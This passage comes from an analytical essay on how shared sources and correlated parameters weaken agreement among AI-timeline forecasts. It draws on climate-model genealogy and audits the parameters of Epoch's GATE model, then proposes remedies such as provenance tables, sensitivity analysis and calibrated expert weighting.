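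Wendy Parker applied the debate to predictions in *When Climate Models Agree* (2011). One condition she examines avoids Orzack and Sober's objection without requiring anyone to know which model is true. If it is likely that at least one model in a group is right about a claim, and all of them agree on it, then the claim is likely to be true. Scientists might have grounds for thinking that at least one model is right if the group had a good record on similar claims, or if its makers had deliberately covered the plausible range of assumptions.

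Parker found that neither assumption was safe for interesting predictions about the future climate. Research centres build the models they want and can afford, and nobody selects the set of models to cover the range of possibilities. She also found little basis for concluding that agreement should greatly increase scientists' confidence or that it makes their evidence more secure. Her argument concerns only what agreement adds to the evidence, and physics and observation also support the claim that greenhouse gases warm the planet.

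AI forecasting models do worse on both of Parker's grounds. They have no track record of predicting AGI, and most of those in the family tree are derived from others in it. The AI Futures Model's developers also list factors it leaves out, such as shortages of training data and the automation of chip production.

Jonah Schupbach gives a more practical test in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* (2018). He argues that agreement from a new method supports a hypothesis when the method rules out a rival explanation for the earlier agreement. The methods can have a lot in common as long as they differ in the respect that matters to the rival explanation.

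The history of Brownian motion shows how this works. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw tiny particles from pollen grains jiggling in water. One possible explanation was that they were alive, and repeating the observation with more pollen would not have tested that. Brown tried powdered glass and minerals, and they jiggled too, which ruled out life as the cause. His observations were not fully independent, because he used the same microscope and the same eyes each time, so they could not have ruled out a fault in the microscope.

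### Three routes to one date

Schupbach's test is useful for judging a recent case of agreement within the AI Futures Model. By the Q2.5 update of 2026, the AI Futures Project had three ways to set the capability level that counts as an Automated Coder: extrapolating METR's time horizons, the speed-up AI gives software engineers, or the annual revenue of the leading AI company. The group was surprised that all three gave similar dates, and took this as a somewhat encouraging sign that its forecasts are robust.

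Chance is unlikely to explain the agreement. If each method could equally well have given any date in a ten-year period, three independent dates would fall within a year of one another about 3% of the time. The agreement is also evidence against an error in METR's task timings, because the revenue and coding speed-up figures don't come from those timings.

The agreement is much weaker evidence against an error in what the three methods share. All three use the same projections of computing power and staff, which the modellers had not updated since the previous December. If computing power grows more slowly than projected, all three dates move later. Two of the methods also depend heavily on Anthropic, whose staff surveys inform the estimates of coding speed-up and whose sales inform the revenue trend.

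The same people chose the parameters for all three methods, and they already had a date in mind. Kokotajlo says he guessed the values without working out in his head what they would imply. Lifland looked at the results of a simplified version before setting his values for coding speed-up. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its forecasters may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, although they mostly tried not to look at the results while choosing values.

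Kokotajlo adds a fourth method, which compares real events with the *AI 2027* scenario. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028. He finds it interesting that this converges with the other three methods. But he helped write the scenario, and the speed-up from AI is also one of the measures in the comparison. He became only slightly more confident and moved his date one month earlier, which seems about right for agreement that rules out some rival explanations but not others.

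### How many climate models are there?

Climate scientists have gone further than AI forecasters in measuring how closely their models are related. In *Climate Model Genealogy*, Masson and Knutti (2011) grouped models by the similarity of their simulated temperatures and rainfall. Models from the same institution tended to fall into the same group, as did models from different institutions that used the same atmospheric component. Knutti, Masson and Gettelman repeated the analysis for the next generation of models in 2013 and found that most were closely tied to their predecessors and some also shared code or ideas with other models.

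*On the Effective Number of Climate Models* (Pennell and Reichler, 2011) estimates how many independent models a group of 24 is equivalent to, by comparing how their simulations of the twentieth-century climate differed from observations. Where two models made similar errors in the same places, the second added little information. The estimate was between 7.5 and 9 independent models, depending on the method. Excluding models from the same centre didn't remove the problem, because there were similarities across the whole group.

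In *Climate Model Code Genealogy and Its Relation to Climate Feedbacks and Sensitivity*, Kuma, Bender and Jönsson (2023) used the scientific literature to trace the ancestry of 167 models and sorted them into 12 main families. Of these models, 114 had taken part in the international comparisons that climate assessments draw on. Models in the same family often had similar climate properties, so a large family can pull an unweighted average towards its own result.

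AI forecasters could trace their models' ancestry in the same way, since the models are few and mostly well documented. But they can't yet copy Pennell and Reichler's method. A climate model simulates the weather at thousands of places over many decades, and scientists can compare each value with a measurement. AI forecasters don't yet have a measurement to compare with a predicted date of full automation.

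Even eight effective models is a large group by the standards of AI forecasting. Climate models also share equations for air motion and heat transfer that physicists have tested in other settings, so a common ancestor is less worrying there. Nobody has tested the equations for how AI speeds up its own development in the conditions where they matter most.

### Moving together because AI is progressing

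Sarma and colleagues could best reply that forecasts move together because they all reflect real progress. If AI improves faster than expected, competent surveys, markets and models should all produce earlier dates, even if no forecaster reads anyone else's work.

In the example with two models, if early and late are equally likely, each model reports "early" 55% of the time overall. When the first reports "early", an independent second model does so 66% of the time, because both reports depend on the truth. If the second model has a 50% chance of copying the first, the figure is 83%. Correlated forecasts therefore don't by themselves show that anyone copied, and telling 66% from 83% would take dozens of comparable cases.

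Recent results also suggest that the moves towards earlier dates were justified. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it too. Company leaders mostly overestimated it, but only slightly.

In a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters for the longest task that AI would complete with 80% reliability on METR's benchmark by the end of the year. The median answer was 3.4 hours from experts and 3.5 hours from superforecasters. On 8 May, METR added a model that had already reached 3.1 hours.

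This evidence supports the reply, but it also shows that very different groups can be wrong in the same direction. Before the recent progress, their agreement on later dates would have looked like robust support for those dates.

The timing of a revision and the reasons given for it can help show whether a forecaster is responding to progress in AI or copying another forecast. A forecaster who responds to progress should revise after a new result appears, whether or not anyone else has published a new date, while one who copies should revise after another forecast comes out, even if AI has not changed. Kokotajlo's February 2025 revision followed a colleague's argument, though he thought the recent slowdown in one kind of AI training had probably made him receptive to it. His April 2026 revision followed new test results and the release of Claude Opus 4.6. Many revisions will have both causes,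 because an influential forecast often comes out soon after the result that prompted it.

Rerunning an old model with new data is a cleaner test because the equations stay fixed, so any change in the forecast date must come from the data. Davidson's model passes this test, since faster growth in computing power and algorithms is enough to move its date earlier. In December 2025, by contrast, the AI Futures Project moved to later dates largely because of new equations and revised judgements. Those changes may have been improvements, but they are not a second measurement of how fast AI is progressing.

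When forecasters respond to the same signs of progress, their agreement is good evidence that the progress is real. It is weaker evidence for the date of full automation, because each forecaster still has to estimate how much more progress that will take. Kokotajlo and the Forecasting Research Institute's experts could all see METR's results in the spring of 2026. At that time, his median for AI that matches top experts was about 2029, while the experts' median for AGI was 2050. Their definitions differ, but probably not by enough to explain a gap of about 21 years.

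## Ways to reveal and reduce dependence

Readers usually have to work out from citations and acknowledgements whether two forecasts share a source. Modellers could save them much of this work by publishing a record of where each parameter's value came from, back to the original data or judgement. They could also use that record to test how far a forecast depends on any one source.

### Provenance tables

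A provenance table has a row for each parameter. The modeller enters the value, its original source, the people who supplied the data or judgement, any stake they have in the answer, and the other parameters that rest on the same source. The original source is whoever took the measurement or made the guess, not a paper that only quotes the number.

Eli Lifland, for example, told Epoch AI (2026) that he had used its capabilities index to estimate the recent rate of software progress for his group's next model. His table would name Epoch as the source. Under stakes, it would mention that the index grew out of research Google DeepMind commissioned, which a reader may want to know even though it doesn't make the index wrong. The last column could also list uses outside the model. METR's estimate that Anthropic had doubled its pace relied on Anthropic's version of the same index, so a flaw in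 the index's design could affect both the model and the measurement that seemed to refute it.

### An audit of GATE

Epoch's GATE model, which inherits parts of Cotra's and Davidson's models, is a good candidate for an audit because Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues (2025), in *GATE*, give a range and a justification for nearly every default value. In its documentation, Epoch AI names four parameters as the most important: the computing power needed to train AI that can do every task, the "FLOP gap fraction", and the returns to hardware and software research. Two others are worth adding: the ceiling on software efficiency and the exponent that sets how steeply costs rise when companies expand their computing capacity quickly.

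The training requirement of 10^36.5 operations of effective compute comes from Cotra's comparisons with the brain and evolution. The FLOP gap fraction determines when automation starts to spread. The largest training run at the start of the simulation used about 10^25.7 operations, 10.8 orders of magnitude below the requirement. The modellers judged that substantial automation could begin at 10^30.5 operations, after another decade of growth. That leaves six of the 10.8 orders of magnitude, or about 55%.

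Davidson calculated the returns to hardware research by dividing the growth in computing power per dollar by the growth in cumulative research spending. Epoch AI credits the computing series to Cotra and the spending series to the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. The software figure comes from a 2024 study by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho, who all helped build GATE.

| Parameter | Default | Original source | Who made the estimate | Link to other parameters |
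|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training requirement | 10^36.5 operations | Comparisons with the brain and evolution | Cotra, later on Epoch's board | Used to calculate the FLOP gap fraction |
| FLOP gap fraction | 55% | Judgement, based partly on Epoch's compute trend | GATE's makers | Changes with the training requirement |
| Returns to hardware research | 5.2 | Hardware prices and research spending | Davidson, later on Epoch's board | Price data credited to Cotra |
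| Returns to software research | 1.25 | Study of several kinds of software | Three of GATE's makers | Same study used for diminishing returns in hardware research |
| Ceiling on software efficiency | 10,000 times the 2025 level | Extension of past trends | GATE's makers | Same trend studies used for the initial growth of software efficiency |
| Exponent for expansion costs | 4 | None given | GATE's makers | None stated |

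Epoch AI gives no source for the exponent of 4. The modellers assume a higher exponent than the 2 they use for ordinary capital because they reason that chip production is harder to expand. The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed the model for Epoch, called its assumptions about the costs of expansion controversial.

The paper and the documentation cite 15 works in support of the six values. Seven are by Epoch or people who built GATE, and two are by Cotra and Davidson. Four of the other six are used in a rough calculation about image recognition, which suggests that software could become ten billion times as efficient, but the modellers did not use that figure as their default. The only outside works behind the defaults are therefore Bloom and colleagues' data on research spending and a study by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues of how far language models could affect jobs.

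The audit doesn't show that any of the values is wrong. Epoch's researchers cite themselves partly because few other people have measured these things, and Cotra and Davidson wrote their reports before Epoch had its own board. GATE also has much better evidence for some other parameters. Its figure for people's willingness to shift consumption over time draws on a review of 2,735 estimates, and its figure for how quickly companies can add computing capacity draws on 635 chip factory projects. But Epoch doesn't list either among the four parameters that matter most.

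Tracing the values also turns up an easily missed reused estimate. GATE needs an estimate of how much faster research goes when spending rises. For software, the modellers start from a value of 0.4 for Stockfish, a chess program, because it had by far the best data. To convert money into research labour, they multiply this by 0.35, for which they cite no source, and get 0.14. They then use the same 0.14 for hardware. If chess programming is a poor guide to research in general, GATE is wrong about both software and hardware.

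A second problem concerns the returns to software research, which Epoch AI defines as one parameter, λ, divided by another, φ, and reports as 1.25. The defaults in *GATE* are 0.14 for λ and 0.32 for φ, which give a ratio of 0.44. The modellers applied the factor of 0.35 to λ but not to the number they used to calculate φ. They may have had a reason, since doubling a research budget doesn't double the research. But progress speeds up if the ratio is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1, so a modeller who copied 1.25 from the documentation would assume the opposite of one who calculated 0.44 from the paper.

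Making a table like this mainly takes time, and the table misses any influence that isn't cited. For example, GATE thanks Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo for feedback, but readers can't tell whether their comments changed any of the numbers.

### How much of the uncertainty comes from one source

A sensitivity analysis measures how much each parameter contributes to the uncertainty in a forecast. The AI Futures Project published a basic one for its model, and Epoch AI said it planned to release one for GATE. In the variance-based kind, the analyst calculates how much the forecast's variance would fall, on average, if someone learned a parameter's true value. To find out how much depends on a source, the analyst does the same for all the parameters that rest on it. If Y is the forecast and G is that group of parameters, the group's share is

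Var(E[Y | G]) / Var(Y)

where E[Y | G] is the average forecast once the values in G are fixed.

Suppose the logarithm of a forecast quantity is the sum of five terms, each with a variance of 0.25. Three come from one source, and each pair of these has a correlation of 0.6. The other two are uncorrelated with any other term. The three linked terms have a combined variance of 1.65, as in the earlier product example, and the other two add 0.5. The source therefore accounts for 1.65/2.15, or 77%, of the variance, although it supplies only 60% of the terms.

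Analysing the parameters one at a time would be confusing here because the five shares would add up to 192%. The three linked terms would get 56% each, since learning one also gives information about the other two, and the two unrelated terms would get 12% each.

Of the 77% of the variance, 63% comes from error that the three terms share and 14% from errors specific to each. Correcting the shared error would remove only the 63%. Removing the full 77% would require measuring all three parameters exactly.

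The calculation takes little computing time if the model runs quickly. The computer runs each simulation twice, keeping the group's values the same and drawing new values for all other parameters. If the group is independent of the other parameters, its share of the forecast variance is the covariance between the two sets of results divided by that variance. With 10,000 simulations, each additional source takes another 10,000 runs.

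The main weakness is that the modeller still has to supply the correlation. If the modeller guesses 0.2 instead of 0.6, the source's share falls from 77% to 68%, and the calculation provides no way to check which guess is better. Variance is also a poor measure for a model in which AI sometimes never arrives, because a few extreme dates can dominate it. The modeller can avoid this by studying the probability of arrival before a particular year instead of the arrival date.

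### Running the model without a source

In a leave-one-source-out run, the modeller removes a source, replaces every value that depends on it with the best alternative, and runs the model again. The provenance table determines which values have to change together. Hadshar did something similar when she put superforecasters' inputs into other people's models, but she chose which inputs to replace based on which forecasts were available.

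Suppose a modeller replaces Cotra's training requirement in GATE with a different source's estimate of 10^34 operations. If the FLOP gap fraction stays at 55%, automation starts to spread at 10^29.4 operations. But GATE chose 55% so that automation would start at about 10^30.5. Keeping that starting point with the new requirement takes a fraction of 42%. Leaving the fraction at 55% would bring the start of automation forward by more than two years at the pace GATE assumed, even though nobody had changed their mind about when it would start.

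The computer time is negligible, but finding good alternatives can take a lot of work. Sometimes there are none, and the modeller can only try a wide range of values. An alternative can also depend on the source it is meant to replace. Someone who dropped Davidson's figure for hardware returns and calculated a new one from the same price data would have removed very little of the dependence.

Rerunning a forecast without one of its sources measures how much the forecast depends on that source. A large change in the date doesn't show that the source was bad. Removing METR's time horizons from the AI Futures Model, for example, might move its forecast by years only because the estimate that replaced them was a poor guess. The version with every source included may still be the most accurate.

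### Asking about related parameters together

Surveys often ask for each parameter separately, which gives the modeller a range for each one but no information about how they vary together. In a joint elicitation, experts answer questions about several parameters at once. For example, an organiser could ask an expert to suppose that the returns to hardware research were at the 90th percentile of her range, and then ask for her new median for software. If her median moves from the 50th percentile of her original software range to the 75th, the correlation under a Gaussian copula is about 0.53. The 75th percentile of a normal distribution is 0.674 standard deviations above the mean and the 90th is 1.282 above it, and the correlation is the first number divided by the second.

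It helps to ask for the reason as well, because a better study could remove a link that comes only from shared evidence.

Modellers can sometimes avoid dependence between parameters by choosing different ones. For GATE, they could ask experts directly how much training compute AI would need before automation began to spread, and calculate the FLOP gap fraction from the answer. A change in the training requirement would then change the fraction automatically.

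Six parameters form 15 pairs, so joint elicitation takes much more of the experts' time than asking for six ranges. Conditional questions are also hard to answer well, as the discussion of Carlsmith's premises showed. Experts who share a mistaken view of AI research may agree on the wrong correlation as easily as on the wrong value.

### Weighting experts by their answers to test questions

Forecasters can also change how much weight each expert gets. The best-known method is the mathematician Roger Cooke's classical model. The organiser adds test questions whose answers the organiser knows but the experts don't, and gives more weight to experts who do well on them. McAndrew, Wattanachit and colleagues (2019), in *Aggregating predictions from experts*, note that experts who score below a chosen threshold get no weight.

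In the usual version, experts give a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for each question. If an expert is well calibrated, about 5% of the true answers fall below the lowest value, 45% fall in each of the two middle intervals, and 5% fall above the highest value. The organiser calculates

2N × Σ s ln(s/p)

where N is the number of questions, s is the share of answers that fell in each interval and p is the expected share. This number is larger the further the expert was from perfect calibration. The calibration score is the approximate probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. To get the expert's weight, the organiser multiplies the score by a measure of how narrow the expert's ranges are.

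Suppose two experts are tested on ten questions. For the first, five correct answers fall in each of the two middle intervals, which gives a score of 0.55. For the second, three fall in each middle interval and four fall above the expert's 95th percentile, which gives a score of 0.008. If their ranges are equally narrow, the first expert gets about 67 times as much weight as the second.

This is a strong defence against overconfident experts, but it does little about correlated ones. The model scores each person separately, so two experts who always make the same errors can both get a high weight. McAndrew and colleagues list correlated experts among the major challenges in combining forecasts. The test questions still provide a set of known errors, which forecasters of advanced AI otherwise lack. If nearly all the experts err in the same direction, the organiser has found a shared bias.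 Measuring the correlation between two experts takes more questions, because with only ten the estimate has a standard error of about 0.3.

The evidence gives only modest support to elaborate weighting. McAndrew and colleagues report that advanced methods, including ones that weight experts by past performance, improve only marginally on a plain average. That finding covers such methods in general, so Cooke's model could do better or worse than most. One likely reason for the small gain is that a short test can't reliably separate good experts from bad ones. An expert whose 90% ranges contain the truth only 70% of the time still has a 15% chance of capturing at least nine of ten answers.

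Writing the test questions is also difficult, because AI experts already know many of the published results that would make good ones. The questions may also not resemble the forecast. A question about the cost of the largest training run in 2024 would have favoured the specialists in the XPT over the superforecasters, but knowing what companies spend on chips is a different skill from judging when AI will be able to run a laboratory.

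### Recruiting outsiders and organising disagreement

Sarma and colleagues recommend bringing econometricians, cognitive scientists, historians of technology and researchers who study complex systems into AI forecasting. They hope that people from these fields will notice blind spots and question assumptions that AI forecasters share.

The drawback is that outsiders may know less. McAndrew and colleagues cite research in which experts forecast more accurately than novices, although large crowds of novices have sometimes matched them. But economists have relevant expertise on some questions in an AI model, such as the cost of expanding an industry quickly and the returns to research spending. Golub's doubts about GATE concerned the cost of rapid expansion. Modellers could ask each outsider only about the parameters closest to that person's work.

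Outsiders also need an introduction to the subject. If the organisers give them all the same reading list, and AI forecasters wrote everything on it, the outsiders may take on the errors they were supposed to expose. Asking for their first estimates before they read anything would preserve more of their independence, though some of those estimates would be badly informed. The organisers could then compare them with estimates made after the reading.

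Experts' backgrounds are an unreliable guide to whether their opinions will differ. Sarma and colleagues observe that people who have similar training, work in the same organisations and see the same data often reach very different conclusions about AI. They consider structured disagreement more useful than consensus, and want forecasters to find out whether experts differ about facts, theories or values.

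Two forecasters who use the same model can trace a disagreement about facts by swapping parameter values. Suppose one gets 2030 and the other 2036, and they differ on two parameters. If the 2030 forecaster adopts the other's value for the first parameter, the date moves to 2032. Adopting only the second value moves it to 2033, and adopting both moves it to 2036. The first parameter therefore accounts for two or three years of the six-year gap and the second for three or four, depending on which is changed first. They would do best to look for new evidence on the second parameter.

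This doesn't help if they disagree about the equations, and a debate can take a long time without resolving much. Rosenberg and colleagues' two groups talked for eight weeks and barely changed their views. Organisers who recruit people for their opposing views can also create a wider spread of opinion than exists in the field, so that spread shouldn't be used as a measure of uncertainty.

### Independent validation

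Sarma and colleagues want influential AI models to face the kind of scrutiny that climate and economic models get, with validators challenging the core assumptions, publishing sensitivity analyses and comparing predictions with outcomes. They recommend spreading this work across universities, civil society, governments and international partnerships, and keeping it independent of the organisations whose future it concerns.

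Some checks of this kind have appeared since the recommendation, though it may not have prompted them. One is METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic, though Anthropic supplied the data. Another is the AI Futures Project's comparison of METR's estimate with the project's own earlier forecasts. The comparison was unusually frank, but the people who made it had also built the model.

Epoch had already asked outsiders to review GATE and published their comments online. Greenblatt wrote that he spent about three hours on his review and skipped or skimmed some sections. That was enough time to judge the general approach, but checking the source of every parameter would take much longer.

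GATE is also difficult to compare with outcomes because it calculates the investment that would maximise people's welfare over time, and Epoch AI warns that the model's figures for the first years can be quite different from real investment. A mismatch with actual spending in 2026 would therefore not show which parameter was wrong. In January 2026, Epoch AI said that further work on the model would involve calibrating it with real-world data.

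The hardest part may be finding qualified people who are independent. Sarma and colleagues thank Cotra and Kokotajlo for feedback on their review, along with Arvind Narayanan, who expects AI to transform the economy slowly. A statistician from another field could check GATE's citations, correlations and arithmetic without knowing much about AI. But only someone who knows the subject could judge whether 10^36.5 operations is a sensible training requirement, and most of those people already know Cotra's estimate.

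### When a wider range changes a decision

Correcting for shared sources often widens the range of forecasts, and a government told "between 2028 and 2070" may reasonably ask how to act on it. Whether the extra width matters depends on the decision. In the five-term example, the chance that the quantity is at least ten times its median is 2.0% if all the terms are independent and 5.8% if three of them correlate at 0.6. Suppose that preparing for this outcome costs $1 million and prevents a loss of $30 million if it happens. Preparation is then worthwhile if the chance is above 3.3%, so accounting for the correlation changes the decision. If preparation prevented a loss of only $10 million, the chance would have to be above 10%, and preparing would not be worthwhile with or without the correlation.

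When the range is too wide to settle a decision, Sarma and colleagues suggest preparing for several plausible futures and agreeing in advance on what would trigger a change of plan. Their examples include AI that completes several-week software projects without help and AI that automates more than half of AI research. Such triggers let a government wait for evidence without trusting any particular date, but if progress is very fast, the government may have little time to act once a trigger is reached.

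Research funders can also use a wide range to decide what to measure next. In the five-term example, the 95th percentile of the forecast quantity is about 124 times the 5th. Measuring one of the two unrelated parameters perfectly would reduce this ratio to about 93, while removing the error that the other three parameters share would reduce it to about 19.
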